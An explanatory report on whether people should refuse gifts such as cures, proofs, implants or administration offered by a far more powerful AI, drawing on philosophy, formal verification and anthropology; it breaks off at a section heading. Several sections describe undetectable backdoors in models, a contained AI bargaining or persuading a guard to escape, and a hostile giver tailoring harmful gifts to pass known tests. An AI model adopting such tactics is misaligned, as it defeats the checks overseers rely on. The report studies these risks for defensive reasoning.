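# When to Refuse Capabilities Offered by a Far More Powerful AI

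## What counts as a capability gift

A capability gift is something a stronger party provides, asking nothing in return, that lets the recipient do or have what it could not on its own. A hospital that a wealthy state builds for a poor one is an example. The harder cases involve an AI system much stronger than any person or government, which might offer cures, mathematical proofs, money or better memories, or offer to run a ministry competently. This report is about when people should refuse such gifts, even if the giver means well.

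In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He thought such a system could end disease and ageing, widen people's intellectual and emotional capacities, and take over many decisions about ethics and policy. If people refused a real cure, those it would have saved would die. Bostrom also warned of a "false utopia", a state of affairs that looks desirable beforehand but in which people have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

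The giver is the AI system that makes the offer, together with whoever directs it. The recipient is the person, group, state or species that decides whether to accept. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) contrasts an obedient AI, which does what its user wants, with a sovereign one, which follows its own goals and constraints while acting broadly in the common interest. A gift from an obedient system is in effect a gift from the company or government that commands it. An AI system is aligned when its aims match what the people affected want or would endorse. Obedience alone does not ensure this, since the makers of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves, a risk Bostrom listed.

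### Trades, tools and handovers

A gift differs from a trade in that the giver wants nothing in return. The Roman Stoic Seneca held in *On Benefits* that a giver who wants something back has made an exchange of commodities. A chatbot offered free in return for users' personal data is therefore a trade, and so is a vaccine that a government supplies in return for a military base. People can judge a trade by asking whether what they get is worth what they give up. With a gift, they hand over nothing in exchange, so any drawback must lie in the thing itself or in the tie it creates with the giver.

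Seneca thought that a borrower is free after repaying a loan, but that someone who repays a kindness remains bound to the benefactor. He therefore advised taking more care in choosing a benefactor than in choosing a lender. It is unclear how much of this applies to an AI giver, because Seneca's kind of debt depends on goodwill. He describes a lion that protected its former keeper from the other animals in the amphitheatre, and says it conferred no benefit because it had no kindly intention. If an AI system has no such intentions, nobody owes it gratitude, though they may owe some to the people who direct it. The definition of a capability gift leaves out goodwill, because a drug can cure or an implant can fail whatever the motive behind the offer.

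The user of a tool is in charge of it. Aguirre describes a range from passive systems, which supply information and leave the user to act, to autonomous agents, which act with little outside input. He wants developers to build Tool AI, his term for systems that may be very capable but never combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, so that people can keep control of them. A biologist who uses such a system to search for drug candidates sets the task, reads the results and can stop at any point. The same system can be a tool for one party and a giver to another. For example, a company that directs an AI to design a drug is using a tool, but if the AI then offers the drug to a country free of charge, that country is being offered a gift.

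A handover gives AI systems final authority over decisions that shape a society's direction. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, distinguishes whether machines should govern people from whether people should let machines do more of their work. Someone who accepts a capability gift gains an ability and keeps the final say. In practice, that final say can become a formality, even if no authority has officially been handed over. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose AI adviser repeatedly gives good advice, and asks at what point the human role is reduced to clicking "yes, go ahead".

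### Four kinds of gift

Capability gifts fall roughly into four kinds: solutions, resources, enhancements and continuing services. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the recipient would still have if the giver disappeared.

A solution is an answer to a problem, such as a proof, the formula of a drug or the design of a cheaper battery. The recipient can copy it and the giver cannot take it back. FindLaw's legal dictionary entry *Gift* calls a gift "completed" when control of the property is beyond the donor's reach, which happens almost as soon as a solution is published.

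Resources are things people spend or use up, like money, energy or computing time. A single transfer is complete once it is made, but a giver who pays monthly can stop in any month.

An enhancement changes the recipient, for example by raising intelligence, lengthening life or altering mood. Bostrom listed fine-grained control of emotion and motivation among the technologies a superintelligence would probably develop. Some enhancements, such as a one-off genetic change, would be complete once made, while others would need lifelong upkeep.

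In a continuing service, the giver keeps doing the work, such as diagnosing patients or defending a power grid. The recipient never gains control, so by FindLaw's test the gift is never complete. The recipient relies on the service if losing it would only return them to where they were before, and depends on it if losing it would leave them worse off than if they had never accepted it.

Real offers will often mix solutions with services. For example, a cure is in practice a service if only the AI can calculate the dose and must do so for each patient.

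### What makes a giver far more powerful

A far more powerful giver knows more than its recipient, can do more, and can manage without the recipient. In ordinary life, each of these advantages exists without the others, and people have ways of coping with each, but a superintelligence could have all three at once.

Because of the knowledge gap, the recipient cannot work out alone whether an offer is good. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would also answer moral questions more accurately than people do, to the extent that reasoning can answer them, and that it could estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time. The giver might then know better than the recipient whether the recipient would end up glad of the gift. That is a strong reason to accept if the giver is aligned, but the same gap would make misalignment very hard to detect.

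The action gap concerns speed and reach. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person working remotely can do. It could run as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Aguirre asks what it would be like to be the chief executive of a company where everyone else worked a hundred times faster. He also compares a person in command of a superintelligence to a fern in command of General Motors. The bylaws might oblige the company to do what the fern wants, but he argues that the two differ so much in speed and range of action that "control" does not apply. The fern seems an overstatement, since people, unlike ferns, can say what they want. But the comparison with a slow executive still shows the problem,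 because by the time the executive objects to one decision, the staff have acted on many more.

An AI could know more than its users but have little power to act. One example is an AI that only answers questions from an isolated computer, although Bostrom thought it might persuade its keepers to let it out.

The independence gap is the least familiar. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) examines the passage in which David Hume gave the classic account of it. Hume imagined creatures who lived among humans and could reason, but were too weak in body and mind ever to make anyone feel their resentment. He concluded that humans would owe them gentle treatment but not justice. His reasoning was that rules of justice and property exist because they are useful, and they are useful between parties of roughly equal power. Where one side can take what it likes without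 inconvenience, the rules serve no purpose, and the weaker side keeps its possessions only by the stronger side's permission. In a note, Zagorac reports the philosopher Brian Barry's comment that humans could themselves be the weak creatures if they met a species with advanced technology.

Hume's criteria have serious critics as an account of what the strong owe the weak. Martha Nussbaum objects that they exclude women, animals and people with disabilities. The criteria are harder to dismiss as a forecast of how the strong will behave. A surgeon knows far more than a patient but still needs patients, fees and a licence. A giver that needs nothing from the recipient will keep its promises only if it, or the people directing it, choose to.

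As of December 2026, the knowledge gap has opened in some areas. Specialists had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, since 1859; last month a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved it. People still direct such work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the mathematician, Levent Alpöge, guiding the search and crediting Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) records that the company OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in September. For now, the giver is likely to be a company or a state acting through an AI. AI systems cannot yet do without humanity, because they need people to supply their chips, electricity and money, but a large company can already do without any one customer,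 and perhaps without any one small country.

### Five cases

The following cases are invented. In each, the giver charges nothing and means well as far as anyone can tell, and the gift has passed every test people know how to run.

1. The proof. An AI system supplies a proof of a conjecture that has defeated mathematicians for a century. A checking program confirms every step, but the argument is too long for any person to follow.
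2. The drug. The AI supplies the formula of a pill that halts a common and fatal dementia. Ordinary factories can make it. In trials with 40,000 patients over five years it works and does no visible harm. Nobody understands how it works.
3. The implant. A device in the brain gives a healthy person near-perfect recall. The AI has to retune it every week, and no human engineer can do the retuning. Nobody knows whether the person's old memory would return if the device failed.
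4. The income. AI-run farms and factories produce most of what a country consumes. Every adult receives a monthly payment of twice the old average wage, with no conditions on how they live or spend it.
5. The administration. An AI system collects a country's taxes, pays its benefits, issues its permits and plans its roads, with fewer errors than the civil service made. Parliament still passes the laws and may dismiss the system at any time. After ten years few officials remember how to do the work.

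The proof and the drug are solutions, the income is a resource that arrives over time, the implant is an enhancement tied to a service, and the administration is a service that is close to a handover. A gift that is more dangerous to accept is not necessarily more harmful to refuse. People who go without the drug die of the dementia, while a country that turns down the administration keeps a slower and clumsier civil service, which is a real loss but one that countries already live with.

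### Who refuses, and how

Whether someone should refuse a gift is three separate questions. Refusing is permissible if it wrongs nobody, wise if it serves the refuser's aims better than accepting would, and required if accepting would wrong someone or break a duty. Seneca gives the example of Julius Graecinus, who was collecting money from his friends to pay for public games. Graecinus turned down a large sum from Fabius Persicus because he would not have accepted a drink from the man. That was surely permissible. Whether it was wise depends on how badly he needed the money for the games. Seneca taught that one should not take benefits from the unworthy, so he may have thought the refusal was required.

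Whether a refusal is permissible and whether it serves the refuser's interests are separate questions. A patient who declines the dementia pill out of vague mistrust acts within her rights but quite possibly against her own interests. A government that bans the pill because longer lives would strain the pension budget may do wrong even if the ban serves its own aims very well.

It also matters who is refusing. The patient bears most of the consequences of her own refusal. A state that bans the pill refuses on behalf of citizens who would have taken it, and it owes them reasons that a private person need not give. A mathematician may leave the proof unread because she enjoys working on the problem unaided, but that would be a poor reason for a ministry to suppress it. No body can decline an offer on behalf of humanity, so a refusal by humanity would require every state and company able to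 accept to hold back, and a single acceptance could undo it.

A recipient can also refuse in milder ways, by delaying the gift or accepting it on conditions. A delay might last until the drug trials have run for ten years instead of five, although for patients who die in the meantime it is the same as a ban. As an example of conditions, Seneca writes that if he were a captive and a man of abominable vices offered to pay his ransom, he would take the money as a loan, so that he owed only repayment. A parliament could similarly accept AI administration but keep enough trained staff to run the tax office without the AI, and let the arrangement lapse every few years unless it votes to renew it.

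All of this assumes that the recipient can refuse. Seneca considers a cruel tyrant who would take the refusal of his gift as an insult, and concludes that whoever accepts it is obeying an order, not receiving a gift. He adds that anyone who wants to know whether the recipient accepts willingly must first make it possible to refuse. A far more powerful giver can choose whether to do this. If it doesn't, its offer is an order in Seneca's sense, however much good the gift does.

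## Can the recipient tell what it has been given?

In each of the five cases, the gift has passed every test people know how to run. A cautious recipient might still refuse, because the tests could have missed something terrible. This is the argument from hidden harm:

1. The giver may have aims of its own that conflict with the recipient's.
2. The recipient cannot fully inspect the gift.
3. Some of the harms that a gift could hide are very large.
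4. So the recipient should refuse some gifts, however good they look.

These premises alone do not justify refusing the gift. Most people cannot fully inspect a vaccine or a bridge either, and they would be much worse off if they refused to use them. Justifying refusal because of a possible harm also requires knowing how likely the harm is, how often the tests would catch it, and how large it is compared with the gift's value.

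### What the giver wants

The giver may have aims of its own, since, as Bostrom warns, the makers of a superintelligence could build it to serve only themselves. It could also do harm without wishing anyone ill. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines humans who work for ants and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters near the colonies. The humans end up breeding anteaters on enormous farms and releasing them beside the colonies, so that there are always more to kill. They are sad that the anteaters eat some ants before they can kill them. An AI system trained towards a goal slightly different from what people want could do something similar.

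Even a giver with good aims could be wrong about what a drug will do after thirty years. So the argument still holds without its first premise, but it is weaker, because a very capable giver should make few mistakes. An honest mistake, unlike a deliberate harm, is also not designed to get past the tests.

### From proofs to policies

How much of a gift the recipient can inspect depends on the kind of gift. Formal proofs are the easiest to check. Someone states the theorem in a formal language such as Lean, the author writes the proof in the same language, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI author writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. So the recipient doesn't have to trust the giver, or even understand the proof.

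These proofs can be enormous. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a 13-million-line proof that Claude wrote in 11 days. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines, and nobody can yet explain why it works, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, said he did not understand the proof but had more confidence in it than in "any proof I have ever encountered".

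People still have to make sure the formal statement means what they think it means. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's shared library already contained a reviewed definition. It isn't always easy. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper.

A program is harder to check than a proof because it does things. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. Engineers already tested these libraries by "fuzzing", which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned 239 of these tests into formal statements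 about the compiled programs, and Claude proved them. Each proof shows that for any input under 64 MB, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. This is a much stronger guarantee than a fuzz test, which can only try some of those inputs. The proofs took a few weeks to produce.

The guarantee is also narrow. The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of one type of chip and of Linux. They don't show that the libraries have no other bugs. A program that never crashes could still do harm, for example by quietly sending its user's files to the giver. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop talking about "formally verified software" and name the verified property instead.

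The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, found bugs that such a guarantee did not cover. AI agents had written a file-compression program and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Kirancodes had Claude attack the program with more than 105 million test runs. These found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, and a memory error in the Lean runtime, the underlying software that the proofs assumed to be correct.

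A proof can also be correct and show almost nothing. Suppose someone asks for a program that finds the largest number in a list, but the formal specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program could return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still meet the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 use an existing method to write programs for simple coding tasks. On one set of tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof that referred to a separately stated specification, and 94.7% made no formal claim about what the result should be. The method's prompt never asked for such claims, and a proof without a separate specification can still be meaningful, so the figures mostly show that acceptance by the verifier means little by itself. The team's own system requires the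 proof to refer to a specification, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

However, the amount people have to read can be manageable. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and chip description that people have to get right. A careful team can review that much if it can state exactly what the program is for.

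Nobody can define exactly what it means for a drug to be good for someone, so drugs need trials. Suppose all 40,000 people in the dementia trial took the pill and none suffered some particular serious harm. The doctors can then be 95% confident that this harm strikes fewer than about 1 in 13,000 patients within five years. They have no direct evidence about harms that appear in the twelfth year or in the patients' future children.

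Policies are even harder to judge. A country that lets an AI redesign its road network has no identical country to compare itself with, the effects take decades to appear, and citizens disagree about what counts as success. Keles sees the same problem in user-facing software, such as a screen layout, and compares it to a car seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula. Officials can audit a sample of an AI administration's decisions as long as they still know how to do the work. These audits would show whether the AI applied the rules correctly, but not whether its plan for the country was good.

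### Faults that nobody can find

In some cases, a recipient with full access to what it has been given cannot find a deliberate fault, however carefully it looks. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key guarantee approval by making tiny changes to an application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds that it works very well.

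The team showed how to use the mathematics of digital signatures to add such a backdoor to any model of this kind. Someone who can only query the model and lacks the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. For two fairly simple kinds of model, the team also proved that even an inspector who has the whole model and all its training data cannot tell whether it has a backdoor. Both results assume that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. The second result does not cover today's large language models, but it refutes the general claim that a gift is safe if the recipient has full access to it.

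Later work has found some defences. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. It shows that a defender can work out what sets the backdoor off, given full access to the model and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. This helps against an outsider who tampers with training data, but much less against a far more powerful AI, which would build the model itself and could write the backdoor directly into it. Kaneko's result doesn't cover that case. The defender would also need a way to get the trigger examples.

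*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods meant to remove backdoors without finding them. Suppose a program adds two numbers correctly except on a random 15% of inputs. The user can add a random number to one of them and subtract it from the other, which leaves the sum unchanged, then have the program add the results. If the user repeats this many times with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right. The paper extends this idea to models that make predictions, but only where the true answers follow a suitable pattern, such as a roughly linear one. Nobody knows of such a pattern for whether a country is well governed.

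If the capability is a continuing service, the giver can also replace the system that the recipient tested. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that users today cannot check which model has answered them, and describes progress on cryptographic proofs that would let them do so. A government could use these proofs to confirm that the system running its tax office was still the one it had examined, but they would not reveal a backdoor that the examination had missed.

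### Options outside human concepts

All of these checks depend on people knowing what they want to rule out. Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would probably have options that people could never have imagined and that human concepts would describe poorly. An ant listing dangers might include anteaters, but it would not include anteater farms, and nobody could explain one to it. Similarly, a superintelligence could disclose everything about a gift and the recipient might still not know what to object to.

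One response is to accept only what people can understand. In another of Conitzer's stories, a fungus is killing the ants, and the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not make an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. The dementia pill is like the antifungal, since nobody understands how it works. A rule against accepting gifts that people don't understand would leave the patients to die. It would also be stricter than the rules people have followed in the past. Doctors could see that aspirin helped, and they prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone worked out its main mechanism.

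It is unclear how closely people resemble the ants, since people can ask an AI to explain itself and spend years studying the answer. Conitzer considers whether humans could, with a lot of help, still weigh in usefully on a superintelligence's decisions, but sees no grounds for confidence, and observes that people still lack an intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But physicists can test quantum theory's predictions without that grasp. Similarly, people can judge a gift without understanding it if its effects show up in things they already care about, such as whether patients live or die. The worrying gifts are those whose bad effects would not show up in those things until it was too late.

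### A message from strangers

*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) considers a case in which radio astronomers receive a long message from extraterrestrials whose intentions are completely unknown. People could print a short text or a simple picture and study it on paper, but they would need a computer for anything complicated, and even unpacking a compressed file can mean running the sender's instructions. The paper gives a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as one example of something people would rather read on a computer.

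In the main scenario, the message contains an AI that a government runs on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for slightly more computing power. The cure might be a design for tiny robots that nobody understands. Alternatively, the AI tells a guard that it can save the guard's dying daughter. Hippke and Learned argue that if the AI has any chance of escaping in a given period, it will eventually escape, and that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty.

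Saying "eventually" assumes that the keepers run the AI indefinitely and that the yearly chance of escape doesn't shrink. At 1% a year, the AI has a 63% chance of getting out within a century, but only a 1% chance if the keepers switch it off after a year. The claim about certainty also concerns complex messages as a class. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) similarly argues that a probe that met a more advanced alien AI could not in general prove that their dealings were safe. Neither argument rules out checking a particular message, such as a formal proof of a theorem that people have stated themselves.

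Hippke and Learned say that a risk-averse recipient would have to destroy a complex message, but they "strongly encourage" people to read it because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. They give no numbers, so it is hard to say whether they are right. But they are right to compare the risk with the benefit, because refusing anything that carries a risk would rule out nearly everything.

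### How much risk is too much

Suppose that 5% of gifts are harmful, and that the recipient's checks catch 80% of the harmful ones and pass all the others. Out of 10,000 gifts, 500 are harmful, and the checks catch 400 of these. That leaves 9,500 good gifts and 100 harmful ones that look just as good. Accepting all of them is worth it on average if one loss is less than 95 times as large as one benefit.

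In general, let p be the share of gifts that are harmful and d the share of harmful gifts that the checks catch. The recipient should accept a gift that passes only if

loss ÷ benefit < (1 − p) ÷ (p × (1 − d))

Both loss and benefit are measured against refusing, so the benefit of the dementia pill includes the lives of patients who would die without it. If the checks catch 99% of harmful gifts instead of 80%, only 5 of the 500 get through and the limit rises from 95 to 1,900. The table gives the limit for other values.

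| Share of harmful gifts caught (d) | 1 gift in 1,000 is harmful | 1 gift in 20 is harmful | 1 gift in 2 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 999 | 19 | 1 |
| 80% | 4,995 | 95 | 5 |
| 99% | 99,900 | 1,900 | 100 |

A check that rejected every gift would catch all the harmful ones but be useless, so d is a good measure only if harmless gifts usually pass.

Suppose the dementia pill would save a million lives. With a limit of 95, the recipient should accept it unless its hidden harm could kill more than 95 million people. If the pill can harm only those who take it, more than 95 million people would have to take it and die to exceed that limit, so the recipient should probably accept, especially if doctors introduce it gradually. Now suppose a gift that spreads by itself, like the tiny robots, would also save a million lives but could kill all 8 billion people. The ratio of possible deaths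 to lives saved would be 8,000, and accepting would make sense only if the checks caught more than 99.7% of harmful gifts.

The result is very sensitive to p, which has to be the chance of the particular harm being considered. If only one harmful gift in a thousand would kill everyone, p for that outcome is 0.00005, and the limit with d at 80% is about 100,000. The robots would then pass easily, at least for extinction. Nobody has a record of gifts from superintelligences from which to estimate p, so two reasonable people could reach opposite answers about the same offer.

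People can also disagree about the size of the loss. Those who care about future generations will think extinction is much worse than 8 billion deaths. But anyone who treats it as infinitely bad must refuse every gift with the slightest chance of causing it, and would have to reject a good deal of ordinary science for the same reason. So the premise that some hidden harms are very large supports refusing some gifts, but only when combined with a view about p and d.

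### A giver that knows the test

So far d has been a fixed property of the checks, which is roughly true when faults are accidental. A hostile giver that knows the checks can run them privately and offer only the harmful gifts that pass. If it can do this every time, d against that giver is zero, even if the checks catch 80% of accidental faults. With 5% of gifts harmful, the limit falls from 95 to 19, the same as if the recipient had done no checking.

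In their 2022 work on backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues examined a defence that adds random noise to each input, in the hope of disrupting the tiny changes that trigger the backdoor. The defence works only if the defender knows roughly how large those changes can be. They found that an attacker who knows how much noise to expect, or what type, can design a backdoor that survives it. Similarly, an AI that knows drug trials last five years could design a pill that causes harm in the tenth year. A superintelligence might not need to be told about the test, since it could probably guess what people would try.

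A good track record has a similar weakness. A hundred sound cures are strong evidence that the giver is competent but weaker evidence that it means well, because a giver that planned to cause harm with the next one would want people to trust it first.

Recipients can keep some tests secret or choose them at random after the gift has arrived. They can also wait, which will expose some harms but not those the giver has delayed for longer. Where possible, it is better to ask for the gift in a form where knowing the test doesn't help the giver cheat. For example, reading the code of a sound proof checker won't help anyone get a false theorem accepted. Chaudhuri and colleagues apply this to programs. In their system, a person guides the writing of the specification, and the system accepts the AI agents' proofs only if they match the approved version. Nobody has a comparable check for the pill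 or the tax administration, so with those gifts the recipient's safety depends partly on using tests the giver can't predict.

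## Powers that arrive too early, and enhancements that change the person

A recipient may use a gift badly even if the giver is honest and the gift does exactly what the giver claims. In his essay *Devil's Offers* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses a scene from John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, set in a free society with enormously capable AI systems. A young man called Phaethon is about to come of age and take command of one. His father warns him that he will have godlike powers but only human passions. If Phaethon wants to cut a painful emotion out of his own mind, he will be able to do so at once, and nobody may stop him, because the society forbids no peaceful activity.

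Yudkowsky thinks the AI systems in the novel harm people by being so helpful. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some powers let a person do lasting damage with one bad decision.
2. People who develop a power themselves take a long time over it, and learn about its dangers on the way.
3. People who receive a power as a gift skip both the delay and the learning.
4. So people should sometimes refuse a power that they would be right to use if they had developed it.

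The delay helps even if the person learns nothing. Suppose someone who can alter his own motives on request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a ruinous request on any given day. Over 50 years, the chance that he makes at least one is about 84%. If the same change took three years of study, a single bad day would do nothing. (The 84% treats each day as independent. Someone who has resisted for ten years is probably less tempted than most, so for him the figure is too high.)

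It is less clear that people learn what they need to know. Yudkowsky himself only hopes that people who are smart enough to do something dangerous unaided will also be smart enough not to. The record is mixed. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945. Shoe shops were X-raying children's feet in the 1920s, and regulators took decades to stop them. People who develop a power learn how to make it work, but not necessarily when to leave it alone. Usually only a few specialists develop it, and it then spreads, as guns did, mostly to people who could not have invented it.

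Yudkowsky separates forbidding a power from not offering it. If people became clever enough to rewrite their own minds, anyone who stopped them would be interfering with an ability they had grown into. An AI that never offers to do the rewriting takes nothing away from them. Yudkowsky compares this with gravity. People aren't offered the option of floating off into space and dying, but nobody considers that tyranny, and people who work hard enough can build a spaceship. He places the sale of dangerous powers in a market somewhere between forbidding them and not offering them.

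Whether a giver may withhold options for people's own good is a question about paternalism, but a recipient can turn down a power without giving it up permanently. A country that refuses an AI's design for a mind-altering device can still let its own scientists work on one. How much it loses by refusing depends on how long they would take. Yudkowsky suggests that people should have to do their own engineering for dangerous powers and their own science for the most dangerous, and that a world authority might ban standard textbooks in some fields. He admits that by this point he is inventing plots for science fiction. If this rule covered the dementia pill, patients would die while researchers rediscovered something they could have read.

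### Harm from an offer that nobody takes

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in his 1982 essay *Is more choice better than less?* that an extra option can hurt people even if they are free to ignore it. One of his reasons is that people become responsible for whatever they could have chosen. For example, some people now blame parents for having a child with Down syndrome, which nobody could do before doctors could test a foetus for the condition.

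*Making Suicide an Option* (2009) retells an everyday example from the philosopher David Velleman. You would most like to stay at home this evening, but someone invites you to dinner. Now you can only stay at home by turning down the invitation, which is different from simply staying at home and less pleasant. Velleman uses the example to oppose a legal right to assisted death. A patient with that right has to choose to stay alive, and others may ask her to justify the choice. Velleman accepts that a swift death can benefit some patients, but he argues that the option can harm others who never use it.

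Options also expose people to pressure. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain from being unable to give way. Velleman gives the example of a cashier who is safer not knowing how to open the safe, since robbers have less reason to threaten someone who can't help them. The memory implant could make its users more vulnerable to pressure. A witness with perfect recall can't credibly say that she doesn't remember, so anyone who wants to know what she saw has a reason to threaten her.

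Other people will have the option too. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing the basic rules of their society would want the widest liberty they could get, since nobody has to use it. According to *Dworkin on choice* (Green, 2012), Dworkin replied that everyone gets the same liberty, so a person may object to it even if she never uses it. If most lawyers had the implant, a lawyer who refused it might lose her clients.

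Refusing the gift does not remove these harms, because the offer itself causes them. In another essay, Yudkowsky imagined a Devil who makes someone miserable just by offering wishes that the person never accepts. A rule made beforehand can help. A shop can post a sign saying that its staff can't open the safe, and a parliament can bar employers from asking whether job applicants have implants. These harms are also small next to some of the benefits. A dementia patient may feel pressured by her family to take the pill, but that is a weak reason to wish that nobody had offered it.

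### Steel axes

The best-known study of a simple gift that upset a society is by the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp (1952), in *Human Problems in Technological Change*. It describes what happened when missionaries gave steel axes to the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of the Cape York Peninsula in northern Australia. The Anglican mission opened in 1915, about three days' march from the heart of Yir Yoront country. The missionaries kept out guns and liquor and encouraged goods they thought would improve people's lives. Nearly everyone wanted the short-handled steel axe, and the missionaries gave it away freely at Christmas parties.

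Until then the Yir Yoront had used stone axes, which only adult men made and owned. Women used them most, mainly to cut firewood, and had to borrow one each time from a husband, father or older brother. The stone heads came from quarries 400 miles to the south, through a long chain of trading partners. A Yir Yoront man traded about a dozen spears for one head. The partners did most of their trading at large dry-season festivals. The axe was also a totem, a kind of emblem, of one clan, whose myths explained the axe's place in the world.

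In Sharp's account, the missionaries gave axes directly to women and young men. Many older men distrusted the mission and stayed away, and some then had to borrow axes from their own wives and sons. Women began to speak of "my" axe, which they had never done with a stone one. Men who could get axes elsewhere needed their trading partners less, so the festivals lost part of their purpose and became less fun. Some men prostituted their wives to near strangers in return for axes. The myths did not settle whether the new tool belonged to the clan of the stone axe or to the clan of ghosts and white men. Sharp expected the whole system of belief to collapse and leave people apathetic, as he thought had happened to groups further south.

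This is only partly the kind of harm that Yudkowsky had in mind. The Yir Yoront knew how to use an axe, and Sharp says they used the steel one for little more than the stone one. But nobody, including the missionaries, understood how much else depended on who owned the axes. The Yir Yoront couldn't make the stone axe unaided either, since their country has no suitable stone, so the important change was in who controlled the supply.

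Some of the disruption also helped the people at the bottom. Sharp writes that those who could now get axes became much more independent, though he thought it also left them confused and insecure. If the older men had refused the axes on everyone's behalf, they would have been protecting their own position.

Sharp warned that he could not separate the effects of the axe from those of everything else that was happening, and white settlers had also shot a number of Yir Yoront. The Siane of highland New Guinea are a useful comparison because steel tools reached them through trade. For twelve years, until 1945, no European affected their lives directly, and their economy changed according to their own customs of exchange.

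The collapse Sharp predicted did not happen. In *Goods and Gods*, the anthropologist John Taylor reports on fieldwork he began in 1968 at Edward River, a settlement that included some Yir Yoront and others whom Sharp had studied. People there could still recite their main totems and lead him to the sites. Men still owned the axes, and women had to borrow them. People had also made new myths to explain the new things. In one, God teaches the ancestors to live like white people, but they find the letters and pencils too hard. They return these and the guns, and God tells them to keep their spears. Taylor thinks the anxiety Sharp saw was a short-lived disturbance while people worked out how to get a regular supply of European goods.

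But not everything survived. The settlement held its last big initiation ceremony in 1946. By 1988 alcohol abuse was widespread, and there was a good deal of violence, some of it fatal. When drink caused trouble, people would say, "We don't have the story for that thing", and add that they did not know how to use it yet. This fits Yudkowsky's claim better than anything about the axes does. But the evidence is weak, because Taylor does not try to explain what caused these problems, and by then the residents had lived for decades under missionaries and state officials.

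Sharp also reports that the Yir Yoront turned down the bark canoe, which tribes 45 miles to the north had. The Yir Yoront knew about these canoes and knew that the materials grew in their own country, and they could have made canoes themselves. But their mythical ancestors had not had canoes, so they went on crossing rivers and inlets by clinging to logs, among crocodiles and sharks, and some died as a result.

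### What a user needs to understand

Hardly anyone who has had a vaccine could make one, and vaccines have saved enormous numbers of lives. If people had to refuse everything they could not have developed themselves, they would lose most of medicine.

A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that a vaccine works without the patient's judgement, because it does one thing and she can't direct it. A device for editing one's own motives could do many things, depending on what the user asked for. So the relevant understanding is of how to use a power well, which may have little to do with knowing how to build it. Drivers need to know how far a car travels after they brake, but not how to cast an engine block. Other people's understanding can sometimes substitute for the user's own, which is why pharmacists keep some drugs behind the counter.

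By this standard people can accept the dementia pill and the proof, since neither requires skill. The motive-editing device does require skill, but the argument still favours waiting over refusing for good. An AI that could build such a device could probably also teach people to use it, and it could withhold the controls until they had passed a test, as governments do with cars. It could also build in a delay of several months between a request and its execution, so that people could not change their motives because of one bad day. The worry raised by the steel axes remains. A pill that halted ageing would require no skill, but it would change inheritance, marriage and careers in ways that no user's training could prepare a society for.

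### When the gift changes what the recipient wants

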